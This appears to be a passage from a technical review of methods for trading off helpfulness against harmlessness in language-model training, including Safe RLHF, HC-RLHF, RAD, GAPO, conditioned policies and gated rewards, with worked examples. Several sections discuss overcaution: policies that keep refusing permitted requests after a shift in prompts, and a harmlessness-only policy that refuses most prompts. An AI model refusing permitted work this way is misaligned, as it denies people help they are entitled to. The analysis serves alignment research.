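The final weighted sum also has the right optimum. Write F for average helpfulness minus the KL penalty, and C for average cost. Suppose a policy p* maximises F − λ*C and has an average cost of exactly d. Then for any policy p that stays within the limit,

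F(p) ≤ F(p) − λ*(C(p) − d) ≤ F(p*) − λ*(C(p*) − d) = F(p*).

The first step holds because p is within the limit, which makes the bracket zero or negative. The second holds because p* maximises the weighted sum, and the last because p* meets the limit exactly. No permitted policy does better than p*, so p* solves the constrained problem.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) covers the general case. If at least one policy has an average cost strictly below the limit, the constrained problem and the search for the best multiplier, λ*, have the same value. If the limit makes no difference, λ* is zero. As λ rises, the average cost of the best policy never rises, so a simple search can find λ*. λ* can be interpreted as the amount of F that the policy would gain for each point the developer relaxed the limit.

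The LARA method uses this result without training the policy. It estimates λ* on a small set of prompts, then samples several responses from an unchanged model and picks the one with the highest h − λ*c. For Llama-3.2-3B, the estimate was 0.6. Smaller values led to responses that exceeded the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. Safe RLHF still had the best overall trade-off in the comparison, whether a pair of scoring models or GPT-4o-mini judged the responses.

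The closed-form optimum for weighted sums gives the constrained policy a log-ratio of (h − λ*c)/β minus a constant for the prompt. The limit d affects the policy only through λ*, which also depends on the prompts, the reference model, β and both scorers. Two developers with different limits and different prompts could therefore arrive at the same λ* and, with everything else equal, the same policy.

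Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF's adaptive multiplier with fixed weights on cost of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The extreme weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, as expected, but even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adaptive multiplier. This raises a question because, in theory, the equivalence means that a fixed weight of λ* should do equally well.

There are several possible explanations. The right weight may have been one the team didn't try. The KL penalty may have had a different relative strength, since the formula for the fixed-weight runs does not divide by 1 + λ. GPT-4 judged the outcome, whereas the reward and cost models supplied the training signal. Finally, neither kind of training may have reached its optimum, in which case the changing weight could have led to a better policy than a constant one. This last explanation, if true,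 would be evidence against the first premise of the carry-over argument.

### A new mix of prompts

The final policy doesn't adjust its choices to keep average harmlessness within the limit. Suppose one training prompt in ten resembles the filing-cabinet request, every reply to the other nine has a harmlessness of 1, and the developer requires an average of 0.95. A policy that gives full instructions for half of the cabinet requests and refuses the rest meets the limit exactly, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If half of the prompts after release are cabinet requests, the same choices give an average of 0.75.

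The opposite change makes the policy needlessly cautious. If only one prompt in a hundred is of the cabinet kind, the average is 0.995, and the policy could answer every cabinet prompt in full and still average 0.99. It keeps refusing half of them because the exchange rate it learned hasn't changed.

The policy answers one conversation at a time, usually with no information about the others, so it probably cannot adjust its answers to the current average. Chittepu and colleagues warn that LARA's multiplier may not fit if the prompts in use differ from those used for calibration. They suggest estimating it on many resampled sets of prompts and using one of the higher estimates, but they offer no guarantee that this works.

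### Why training with a limit need not produce a hard limit

People usually use "hard limit" to mean a line that no amount of benefit would justify crossing. A policy with a drive to respect such a limit would refuse a sufficiently harmful request however useful the answer was. The updates in constrained training give no reason to expect the policy to learn this drive.

In every update, the policy receives a score of h − λc for each response. If another developer ran the same training with the same sequence of values for λ, but chose them by hand with no limit in mind, the same random draws would produce an identical policy, including any drives the network acquires. At the final multiplier, a finite amount of helpfulness, λ* points, is enough to offset each point of harm.

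A policy might still learn something like a hard limit for another reason. Dai and colleagues found that their cost model separated responses into two clusters, safe and unsafe. If the difference in cost between the clusters always outweighed any gain in helpfulness available in training, the best reply would always be safe. Training would then reward a strict rule against unsafe replies just as much as a heavy penalty on them. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to test cases where a harmful answer offers far more benefit than it did in training. Fixed weights could produce the same ambiguity, so it is not a reason to favor constraints in particular.

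### Limits on every response

The result for the filing cabinet changes if the limit applies to each response. If every response must score at least 0.4 on harmlessness, the full answer is excluded, and the partial answer wins because it scores 0.4 on helpfulness while the refusal scores 0. This limit therefore selects the compromise, which no weighted sum of the original scores can do.

Dai and colleagues began with a limit of this kind, requiring a cost of zero or less for every response to every prompt. They replaced it with a limit on the average cost because standard reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that every possible response is safe. The difference still matters in later work such as *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), which counts a response as safe only if its own cost is zero or less.

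One way to train for a per-response limit is to penalise only the harm above it. For the filing cabinet, the score becomes h − λ × excess harm, where the excess is 0.4 for full instructions and zero for the other two responses. The full answer scores 1 − 0.4λ and the partial answer scores 0.4, so the partial answer is best when λ is above 1.5. Reducing harm further below the limit doesn't raise the score, and refusals can no longer offset the harm from full answers.

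Here the limit appears in the final objective as the point where the penalty begins. If this rule carried over to the policy, its trade-off should bend in a similar way, with no penalty for harm up to a certain level and a steep but finite one beyond it. With a KL penalty, every response that the reference model might give also keeps some probability, so training can make violations rare but can't exclude them.

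### High-confidence limits

An average measured during training is only an estimate, and the true average might exceed the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add two safeguards in a method called HC-RLHF. During training, they require

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ limit,

where K depends on the number of samples and the confidence the developer wants. After training, they test the policy on prompts they had set aside. If an upper estimate of its average cost is above the limit, the procedure returns no policy at all.

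The standard deviation changes what the policy should learn. In the formula for the policy's updates, the penalty for an extra point of harm is λ for a response of average harm, and it rises by λK for every standard deviation above the average. The exchange rate therefore depends on how harmful the response is, whereas in an ordinary weighted sum it is fixed. In the filing-cabinet example, the mixture of full answers and refusals has a large spread, while the partial answer has none. If the average harmlessness minus K standard deviations must be at least 0.4, the partial answer is best once K exceeds about 0.41. The rule includes the spread only because it makes the average harder to estimate, so K shrinks with more data and the rule approaches a plain limit on the average.

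In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and a permitted failure rate of 10 per cent, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that broke the limit. In a separate test with Llama-3.2-3B at five limits from 0 to −12, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF broke the two strictest, −9 and −12, though each method was run only once per limit. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts. It rated HC-RLHF more helpful on 55 and Safe RLHF on 30, and HC-RLHF more harmless on 46 and Safe RLHF on 29, with ties on the rest.

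The guarantee covers average cost, so it allows rare but severe harm. It also assumes, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge, that prompts after release come from the same distribution as training prompts. The limit itself is hard to interpret, because HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels that fixed the zero point in Safe RLHF. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't determine whether a cost of zero means the same thing for different prompts. A statistically sound guarantee that average cost is below zero may therefore be weaker evidence of actual safety than it appears.

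### Limits on the distribution of harm

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses rare, severe harm more directly with a method called RAD, which compares the trained policy's whole distribution of costs with the reference model's. Ideally, the trained policy would exceed any given level of cost no more often than the reference model does, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance.

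The condition is difficult to optimise, so RAD uses a substitute. It ranks the costs of each model's responses, compares the two lists at each rank, and adds up the gaps where the trained policy has the lower cost. This total must reach a set amount. Ranks where the trained policy has the higher cost don't reduce the total, so meeting the requirement guarantees lower risk only if those cases disappear during training, as the team says they typically do.

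Developers can also give some ranks more weight than others. At convergence, equal weights amount to a limit on the average. Counting only the worst responses instead controls conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost within the worst share of outcomes. In the filing cabinet example, suppose the worst tenth of replies must have an average harmlessness of at least 0.4. The 60/40 mixture falls well short because its worst tenth consists entirely of full instructions, so the partial answer becomes the best choice.

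The experiments, on Qwen2.5-3B, give moderate support for controlling the tail. The cost model classified 93 per cent of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, compared with 97 per cent for the CVaR version of RAD, 92 per cent for the version with equal weights, and 88 per cent for a version that concentrated on a single rank. The CVaR version was less helpful than Safe RLHF, according to the reward model's scores.

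On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version better than Safe RLHF in 29 per cent of comparisons and worse in 25 per cent, with ties in the rest. These rates varied by about 7 points across three training runs, so the 4-point difference is too small to mean much. A version that weighted the ranks exponentially had a larger lead over Safe RLHF, 28 to 20 per cent. The equal-weight version was slightly behind Safe RLHF, which is consistent with any advantage coming from giving the worst cases more weight.

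### Multipliers that do not settle

All of these methods adjust λ in response to the policy's recent behaviour, so the adjustment lags and λ can overshoot. In the filing-cabinet example without a KL penalty, a policy that reached its optimum at every step would give only full answers while λ was below 1. Violating the constraint would push λ above 1, the policy would then refuse everything, and λ would start to fall again. Over time the policy could average 60 per cent full answers and 40 per cent refusals without following that mixture at any moment.

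Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain that for Safe RLHF, standard theory guarantees only that the average over all training steps approaches the optimum, but developers release the policy from the last step. In the simplest case, one variable x moves up in proportion to another variable y, while y moves down in proportion to x. The solution is x = y = 0. With a step size of 0.1, each simultaneous update takes the pair about half a per cent further from zero, so they spiral outwards.

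Their remedy is to anticipate the next step by updating λ with twice the current violation minus the previous one. If average cost was 3 points over the limit and is now 2 points over, the algorithm updates λ as if cost were only 1 point over, so λ starts to rise more slowly before the policy reaches the limit. Li and colleagues prove that with a similar correction to the policy update, the last policy and multiplier both converge to the optimum at a geometric rate. The proof requires bounded rewards, a policy that meets the limits with room to spare, and a reference model that gives every response some probability. It also assumes that the policy can be any distribution. For a real network, they prove only that the last policy comes within a distance of the optimum that depends on the errors in each update.

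They illustrate the method with two responses, one helpful and one not, and a limit that allows the helpful one at most 30 per cent of the time. The reference model already gives it at exactly that rate. Ordinary updates keep oscillating, while the corrected ones settle on the reference model. At the solution, λ* is 1 and the two responses have equal combined scores, so the final objective favours neither. The 30 per cent rate comes entirely from the reference model, so inspecting the policy would reveal no learned limit.

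In a larger test, the team trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF. The corrected method met the limit and ended with better reward and safety scores than the standard one. However, the team chose large step sizes to make standard training unstable, including a learning rate of 0.5 for λ, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in the original Safe RLHF runs, so the result doesn't show that carefully tuned training has the same problem.

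A simpler safeguard is to cap the multiplier, as *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* does. But if λ* is above the cap, λ will stay at the cap, and training will optimize a fixed weighted sum without meeting the constraint's limit.

### What a changing weight leaves behind

If training reaches the exact optimum, the earlier values of λ don't matter, because with a KL penalty there is only one best policy for the final value. Real training often stops short of the optimum, and then the policy may reflect much earlier values of λ.

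In a short run, the policy's log-ratios are roughly the sum of many small updates, each made with the value of λ at the time. The exchange rate between helpfulness and harm is therefore closer to the average λ over the run than to its final value, so a developer who used the final λ as the exchange rate would get the wrong rate.

Several rounds of training have a similar effect even if each one reaches its optimum. In Safe RLHF, each round's policy became the next round's reference model, so the changes accumulated. Suppose for simplicity that the scorers stayed the same and that the three rounds ended with multipliers of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If the weights in each round are scaled to add up to 1, they total 1.97 for helpfulness and 1.03 for cost across the three rounds. Relative to the original model, the final policy would treat a point of harm as worth about 0.53 points of helpfulness, roughly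 twice the last multiplier of 0.25.

A period with a high λ could also leave habits that a later, lower λ fails to remove. If the policy learns to refuse almost every request about locks, it will rarely generate a useful answer to one. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the policy produces, so the policy may take a long time to relearn the useful answer even after the reward weights favour it.

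Researchers could test for such effects fairly easily by training two policies on the same prompts, one with λ falling to a final value and the other with λ rising to it, and comparing their choices in conflict cases. Li and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule these effects out, because two runs could both end close to the optimum and still differ in how they treat conflicts that were rare in training.

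## Pareto methods and policies that take the weights as input

With a weighted sum or a constraint, a developer who wants a different trade-off usually has to train another policy. Researchers use the term "Pareto methods" for several alternatives. Some cover the Pareto front with many policies, either by training one for each pair of reward weights or by training a few and merging them. Others train a single policy but keep adjusting the gradients or reward weights so that neither objective falls behind. A more recent approach trains one policy that, unlike the others, receives the reward weights as input when it chooses a response, so a user can change the trade-off after training.

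### Merging policies to cover the front

Training a separate policy for every pair of weights works but is expensive. *Rewarded soups* (2023) proposed a cheaper procedure:

1. Train one copy of the starting model on helpfulness alone and another on harmlessness alone.
2. Choose weights a and b that add up to 1.
3. Average the two networks, multiplying each parameter of the helpful copy by a and the matching parameter of the harmless copy by b.

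The developer can repeat the last two steps with other weights to get as many policies as they want, with no further training. A merged policy is also one network of ordinary size, whereas multi-objective decoding must run every single-reward policy for each token.

If training has changed the parameters only slightly, averaging the two copies' parameters nearly adds their log-ratios, so the merged policy should have the fixed exchange rate of a weighted sum. This argument does not apply after larger changes.

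Helpfulness and harmlessness seem to require large changes to the model. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) merged two versions of Mistral-7B, each trained on one reward. The version trained for harmlessness refused most prompts, and only 39 per cent of responses from the version trained for helpfulness were harmless. The merged policies scored worse on both helpfulness and harmlessness than policies trained directly on weighted sums of the two rewards.

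Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, found a similar weakness on summarisation tasks. Merged policies did worse at intermediate weights than a policy trained on a range of weights, but better at the extremes, where merging returns a single-reward policy. Wang and colleagues also prove that combining separately trained policies can come close to the Pareto front if the best policies for the individual rewards are similar, but can fail if they are not.

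### How the min-norm rule combines two gradients

An objective's gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises the objective fastest, and its length measures how steeply the objective rises. A weighted sum combines the gradients in the same proportions at every update. Multiple-gradient descent, which the mathematician Jean-Antoine Désidéri introduced, recalculates the proportions each time:

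1. Generate responses with the current policy and compute a gradient for helpfulness, g_h, and one for harmlessness, g_s.
2. Find the α between 0 and 1 that makes the combined gradient v = α g_h + (1 − α) g_s as short as possible.
3. Move the parameters a small step in the direction of v.
4. Stop when v is zero.

With two gradients, the second step has a simple solution. The squared length of v is a quadratic function of α, and setting its derivative to zero gives

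α = (g_s · g_s − g_h · g_s) / ‖g_h − g_s‖²,

where the dots are dot products. If the result is below 0 or above 1, the algorithm uses 0 or 1 instead.

v runs from the origin to the nearest point on the line between the tips of the two gradients. Unless that point is one of the tips, v is at right angles to the line and has the same dot product with both gradients. A small step therefore improves both objectives by the same amount. Li and colleagues prove this for any number of objectives.

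Here are four examples for a network with two parameters. The last column is the gain in each objective for a given small step size.

| g_h | g_s | Weight on helpfulness (α) | v | Gain in each objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.2 | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.8 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.8 | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.2 |
| (2, 0) | (−1, 1) | 0.4 | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.4 |

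In the first three rows, the weight on helpfulness rises from 0.2 to 0.8 only because the helpfulness gradient gets shorter. A point of harmlessness counts for as much as 4 points of helpfulness in the first row and a quarter of a point in the third. People's view of how bad harm is hasn't changed between rows, so the weights can't be a fixed exchange rate that the policy is learning.

The gradients in the last row conflict, because a step along either one alone would make the other objective worse. An equal-weight sum would raise helpfulness and leave harmlessness unchanged, while the min-norm combination improves both.

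### The exchange rate where training stops

The final policy can still have a definite exchange rate. When v is zero, the two gradients point in opposite directions, and no small step improves both objectives. Such a point is called Pareto stationary, and it is also a stationary point of the weighted sum with weights α and 1 − α. If each objective includes the KL penalty and the policy can be any distribution, the policy at that point is the best one for the weighted sum, with the log-ratios that the closed-form solution gives. Its trade-off is linear, but the weights result from training and are not set by the developer.

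Where multiple-gradient descent stops depends on the starting model. In the filing-cabinet example without a KL penalty, every mixture of full answers and refusals is on the front, so training stops at the first one it reaches. If the starting model gives all three responses equally often, training ends with half full answers and half refusals. If it instead refuses 60 per cent of the time, gives the partial answer 30 per cent of the time and gives the full answer 10 per cent of the time, both scores rise by 0.03 and training ends with 75 per cent refusals and 25 per cent full answers. With a KL penalty the front is curved, so different stopping points also imply different exchange rates.

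Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, also argue that multiple-gradient descent may end at an arbitrary point on the front. Their alternative, RACO, uses DPO losses instead of reward scores. It starts from the gradient of the user-weighted loss and adds a correction towards whichever objective is doing worse. The correction can't give an objective more weight than the user did. If the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the correction would use 0.3 and 0.7, RACO reduces the 0.7 to 0.2.

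Chen and colleagues prove that if RACO converges, it converges to a stationary point of the user's weighted loss. A method that changes the gradients can therefore still teach a fixed exchange rate, though here the rate is between two losses, not between points of helpfulness and harm.

The choice of method still mattered in practice. When the weights favoured harmlessness, RACO's policies were slightly less harmless and much more helpful than those from competing methods with the same weights. At equal weights, GPT-5.1, told to prioritise harmlessness, judged RACO better in 47 to 71 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model and the competing method.

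### GAPO on helpfulness and harmlessness

Li and colleagues object to multiple-gradient descent for a different reason. It improves all objectives at the same rate, so an objective that is nearly at its best slows progress on one that could still improve a lot. Their method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length raised to a power p (1 or 2) before applying the min-norm rule, so an objective with a longer gradient improves faster.

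With two objectives and p = 1, both rescaled gradients have length 1, so the min-norm rule always gives α = 0.5. The weights on the original gradients still change during training, since each is inversely proportional to that gradient's length.

Li and colleagues tested GAPO on Mistral-7B, using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF both to train the policies and to score them. These are the results on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts:

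| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68% |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 7.34 | 5.94 | 80% |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82% |

The harmlessness-only policy refuses most prompts, yet its two scores average 2.92, higher than the starting model's 2.06. A high average is therefore poor evidence of a sensible trade-off. GAPO's policies are better on both scores than the starting model and plain multiple-gradient descent.

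Safe RLHF barely changed harmlessness here. Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model already nearly met the constraint, so λ fell quickly. This explanation fits constrained optimization theory, and a stricter limit might have produced a very different result.

GPT-4o also compared the policies with the starting model, using 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 adversarial ones for harmlessness. GAPO with p = 1 again did better than Safe RLHF, and clearly better than GAPO with p = 2, although the scoring models had rated the two GAPO versions similarly. All the runs used the same starting model. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that no widely used test measures whether responses reflect the intended weights.

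P-GAPO, a version that multiplies the length-1 gradients by user weights and adds them, generally did better than weighted sums of rewards when the weight on helpfulness was 0.4 or 0.6, and slightly worse at 0.2 or 0.8. Because stochastic policies have a convex Pareto front, a weighted sum could in theory have reached equally good policies. The weighted-sum runs may therefore have stopped short of their optimum, which would contradict the first premise of the carry-over argument.

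P-GAPO's weights aren't an exchange rate either. On the Pareto front, the two gradients point in opposite directions, so weights of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for the other objective leave a net push of 0.2 towards helpfulness. With exact gradients, the policy would keep moving along the front until helpfulness could rise no further, so the trade-off would depend on when the developer stopped training. Real gradients are noisy, which may allow training to settle earlier.

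### Dynamic reward weighting

Lu and colleagues developed two ways to adjust rewards as training progresses. One uses the *hypervolume*, the size of the region of outcomes that a set of policies dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. After each update, the algorithm measures how much the new policy has enlarged this region and multiplies the next combined reward by a number between 0.5 and 2, using larger multipliers for larger increases. The multiplier applies to the whole sum, so the relative weights of the objectives stay the same.

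The other algorithm does change the relative weights. At each update, it takes the dot product of each objective's gradient with the sum of all the gradients. It then multiplies each objective's weight by a number that grows exponentially with that dot product, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. An objective gains weight when its gradient is long or when improving it also helps the others.

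Lu and colleagues' rule and multiple-gradient descent are both reasonable ways to balance objectives, but they can favour different objectives for the same policy and rewards. In the first row of the gradient example, the dot products are 4 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, so Lu and colleagues' rule would shift weight towards helpfulness. The min-norm rule used in multiple-gradient descent gives helpfulness a weight of only 0.2.

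Lu and colleagues tested the method on maths problems, with equal initial weights on accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Conciseness is quick to learn, and its weight soon fell to about 0.2, with most of the difference going to accuracy. With GRPO on Qwen3-8B, the method reached an average accuracy of 0.836 with 650 tokens per response, compared with 0.830 and 861 tokens for fixed equal weights.

A low final weight in such a run might only mean that the objective was easy to learn. Neither the final policy nor its final weights record the Pareto front, and testing the policy would show only the trade-off it ended with.

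### Training one policy on many weights

A conditioned policy receives a weight w for helpfulness and 1 − w for harmlessness along with the prompt. At each training step, Wang and colleagues draw new weights, generate a response conditioned on them, and reward it with the weighted sum of the two rewards, using the same weights. Their preferred version keeps a separate set of parameters for each reward and averages the sets according to the weights. This resembles merging, except that the sets are trained together under many weightings.

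If training reaches the optimum for every w, the closed-form solution implies that the log odds of one response over another change linearly with w. In the filing-cabinet example with β = 0.1, the share of full answers should rise from 11 to 79 per cent as w goes from 0.4 to 0.6. Carry-over would then mean that the policy applies a different exchange rate for each input, as given by the formula.

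Another way to supply the weights is to write them in the prompt. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, do this in a method called Multi-Objective Control:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and, for each one, a pair of weights from the eleven pairs (0, 1), (0.1, 0.9) and so on up to (1, 0).
2. Write the weights in front of the prompt and generate a response.
3. Score the response on both rewards and rescale the scores. The running average of each reward becomes 1, and a score two standard deviations below it becomes 0.
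4. Compute one update that raises the weighted sum of the rewards and another that moves the rescaled scores towards the weights themselves. The second update applies only if the scores are far enough from the weights.
5. Combine the two updates with the min-norm rule and apply the result with PPO.

The weights therefore set an exchange rate in the weighted sum but act as targets in the other update. A weight of 0 on harmlessness should mean that harm doesn't matter, but in the second role it sets the target harmlessness score two standard deviations below the running average. How strongly this affects the policy depends on the min-norm combination, but even a perfectly trained policy need not have the fixed exchange rate of a weighted sum.

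He and colleagues found that the target update made the policy follow the weights more closely. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the policy's trade-offs come in the same order as the weights and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. With Qwen2.5-7B, the full method scored 0.96. When they removed the target update and kept only the weighted sum, the score fell to 0.56. At least in this run, giving the policy the weights as input and rewarding it by those weights was not enough to make it follow them closely.

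### Tests with unseen weights

To test whether the policy generalized beyond the eleven weight settings used in training, He and colleagues drew four groups of new random weights. On helpfulness and harmlessness, Llama-2-7B trained with Multi-Objective Control scored a tau of 1 in all four groups. Rewards-in-Context, which puts reward values in the prompt and uses supervised training, scored 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 1. Hypervolumes ranged from 13.3 to 15.6 for Multi-Objective Control and from 9.3 to 10.4 for Rewards-in-Context.

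This is good but limited evidence that the policy responds smoothly to the weights. The tau values are consistent with groups of only five weight settings, where one swapped pair lowers tau by 0.2. Tau also measures only order, so a policy could score 1 while changing its exchange rate far too little. Training included both extremes, (0, 1) and (1, 0), and He and colleagues note that every other valid pair lies between them, so the test measures only interpolation.

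Testing how a policy handles new conflicts would require kinds of harmful request that training left out, not just new weights. The published examples with unseen weights include questions about the Green Arrow's real identity and about good fruits for someone with low potassium, where helpfulness and harmlessness hardly conflict.

Control was weaker with humour as a third objective. The average tau was 0.66, and for helpfulness it was 0.51.

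Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, give more reason for caution. They compared several conditioned policies on PKU-SafeRLHF, including their own versions of Multi-Objective Control and of a policy with the weights in its prompt. On Qwen3.5-9B, the prompt-based policy's average helpfulness varied by only 0.30 points across all the weights, and its harmlessness by 0.38. In five cases, giving an objective more weight lowered its score. The other conditioned policies they compared with their own method all had narrower ranges and more of these reversals on this model.

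LambdaMix adds two small sets of parameters, called adapters, to an unchanged network in proportion to the weights. Its scores varied by 1.93 points on helpfulness and 1.98 on harmlessness as the weights changed, with one reversal. Conditioned policies can thus differ greatly in how much they respond to the same weights. Both adapters learn from both rewards, so neither necessarily corresponds to a separate drive.

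For the two largest Qwen models, at least one LambdaMix setting beat each alternative, including dynamic reward weighting, on both scores. With equal weights on Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness. A policy trained only for equal weights, with the same reward normalisation, scored 5.04 and 7.75, so it evidently had not achieved the highest reward possible. However, LambdaMix may have moved further from the starting model, which would incur a larger KL penalty.

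### Missing, extreme or contradictory weights

If the weights select the parameters, they can't be left out, because the software needs numbers to build the network. Setting both weights to zero in LambdaMix removes the adapters and returns the starting model. If the weights are in the prompt, a user can leave them out. Multi-Objective Control always includes them in training, so training never directly determines how the policy responds without them. The policy might behave as if the weights were equal or revert to the starting model's behavior. He and colleagues supplied valid weights in all their tests. A simple check would be to remove the weights from the prompt and see which of the eleven settings the policy's choices most resemble.

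Extreme weights are a problem only outside the range from 0 to 1. He et al. regard such weights as invalid, but a user can still enter 5 and −4. Multi-objective decoding can follow these weights because its formula applies them directly to the policies' probabilities. A policy that takes the weights as text has no such formula, and it may treat a 5 like a 1 or ignore it.

The prompt can also contradict the weights. Suppose the weights favour harmlessness, but the user adds that safety doesn't matter. If the weights are also given as text, the network processes both together, and the user's words could override the weights. If the weights select the network's parameters instead, the user's words cannot change that selection, although they can still affect the response.

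The closest available test used concepts rather than reward weights. In *Steerable by Design* (2026), Pythia-2.8B fine-tuned with a concept in the prompt scored highest for expressing the concept, at 1.61. Mancelle-3B, which had learned to follow such conditions during pretraining, scored 1.31. But the fine-tuned model was less robust to adversarial prompts. If the same is true of reward weights, a policy could follow them well in ordinary tests but stop following them when a user argues against them.

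## Products, minimums and gates

Weighted sums and limits on average harm both lead to a fixed exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness. Under other rules, how much one score adds to the reward depends on the other score. If the reward is the product of the two scores, for example, making a reply more harmless raises its reward a lot if the reply is useful, but not at all if it is useless.

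### Exchange rates that vary

Write r(h, s) for the reward of a response with helpfulness h and harmlessness s. The marginal rate of exchange is the helpfulness a response must gain to make up for a small loss of harmlessness, per point lost. It equals the slope of r in s divided by the slope of r in h. For these four rules it depends on the scores:

- Product: r = h × s. The rate is h/s. At h = 0.8 and s = 0.2, a point of harmlessness is worth 4 points of helpfulness. With the scores swapped, it is worth a quarter of a point.
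- Minimum: r = min(h, s). Only the lower score counts. If harmlessness is the higher one, losing a little costs nothing. If it is the lower one, no gain in helpfulness can make up for the loss.
- Threshold gate: r = h if s is at least t, and 0 otherwise. Above the threshold, harmlessness is worth nothing. A response that falls below the threshold loses its whole reward, however helpful it is.
- Concave transformation: r = u(h) + v(s), where u and v are curves that flatten as the score rises. The rate is the slope of v divided by the slope of u. With square roots for both, it is √(h/s).

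The closed-form optimum from the discussion of weighted sums holds for any reward, whatever formula produced it. Here are its predictions for the filing cabinet, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives the three responses equal probability:

| Rule | Reward: full, partial, refusal | Probability: full, partial, refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | 42%, 16%, 42% |
| Equal-weight sum of square roots | 0.5, 0.63, 0.5 | 17%, 65%, 17% |
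| Product | 0, 0.16, 0 | 14%, 71%, 14% |
| Minimum | 0, 0.4, 0 | 2%, 96%, 2% |
| Gate at s = 0.4 | 0, 0.4, 0 | 2%, 96%, 2% |

The product's figure is 71 per cent and the minimum's is 96 per cent only because the partial answer leads by 0.16 under the product and by 0.4 under the minimum. Halving β would raise the product's figure to 92 per cent. The minimum and the gate give identical policies here, but they would treat a response with h = 0.9 and s = 0.4 very differently.

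A weighted sum can also act like a gate. *BSO* (2026) uses the same closed form with a reward equal to helpfulness, minus a penalty C if the response is labelled unsafe. With C = 1 and β = 0.1, the penalty alone divides an unsafe response's odds by about 22,000. As C grows, the probability of an unsafe response approaches zero.

### Why the compromise wins

The product and the minimum both give zero reward to a response that scores zero on either helpfulness or safety. A full but harmful answer and a safe but useless refusal therefore earn nothing, whereas the equal-weight sum would still reward each for the objective it meets.

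This works only if the developer applies the rule to each response before averaging. The coin toss between full answers and refusals averages 0.5 on both scores. The product of those averages is 0.25 and their minimum is 0.5, both higher than the partial answer's. If the developer instead applies the rule to each response, every response from the coin toss earns zero, so a developer who objects to the coin toss can use the rule to discourage it.

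The preference for compromise also depends on where the scales start. Adding 1 to every score in the example changes the products to 2, 1.96 and 2, which cuts the partial answer's share from 71 to 25 per cent. With negative scores, the product can reward a response that is bad in both respects, since −3 times −3 is 9. Reward models trained on comparisons have an arbitrary zero, so their raw scores are not safe to multiply. The minimum has a similar problem if one scale shifts relative to the other.

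Training may not produce a response even when the reward clearly favours it. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that could gather information with tools and then offer the user options without acting. This behaviour usually scored perfectly on safety and highly on helpfulness, and some of the DPO training data came from models that scored highly on both. Every rule in the table would rank this behaviour above a response that does well on only one objective. Yet optimising for both objectives at once only moved the agents along the same line, on which safer agents were less helpful.

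### Llama 2's switch

An early rule of this kind for a widely used model appears in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its open-weight chat models. Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, each with scores between 0 and 1, and chose between them for every response:

- If the prompt carried a tag saying it might elicit unsafe responses, or if the safety score was below 0.15, the reward was the safety score.
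- Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score.

The training code then converted the scores from the range 0 to 1 back to their original range, put them on a common scale and subtracted a KL penalty.

Ignoring the rescaling, an untagged filing-cabinet prompt gives rewards of 0, 0.4 and 0, the same as for the gate in the table, so the partial answer gets 96 per cent. With the tag, only safety counts, and the refusal gets 99.7 per cent. The policy never sees the tag, so it has to learn which prompts resemble tagged ones. If the policy learned this rule exactly, it would classify the request and then make no trade-offs.

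At a threshold of 0.15, 89 per cent of the responses that the safety model flagged in Meta's test set were unsafe, but it flagged only 55 per cent of the unsafe responses. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe response that it missed would earn its full helpfulness score. The switch could also give a response below the threshold a higher reward than one above it. For example, a response with a safety score of 0.14 would earn 0.14, whereas one with a safety score of 0.16 and a helpfulness score of 0.05 would earn 0.05.

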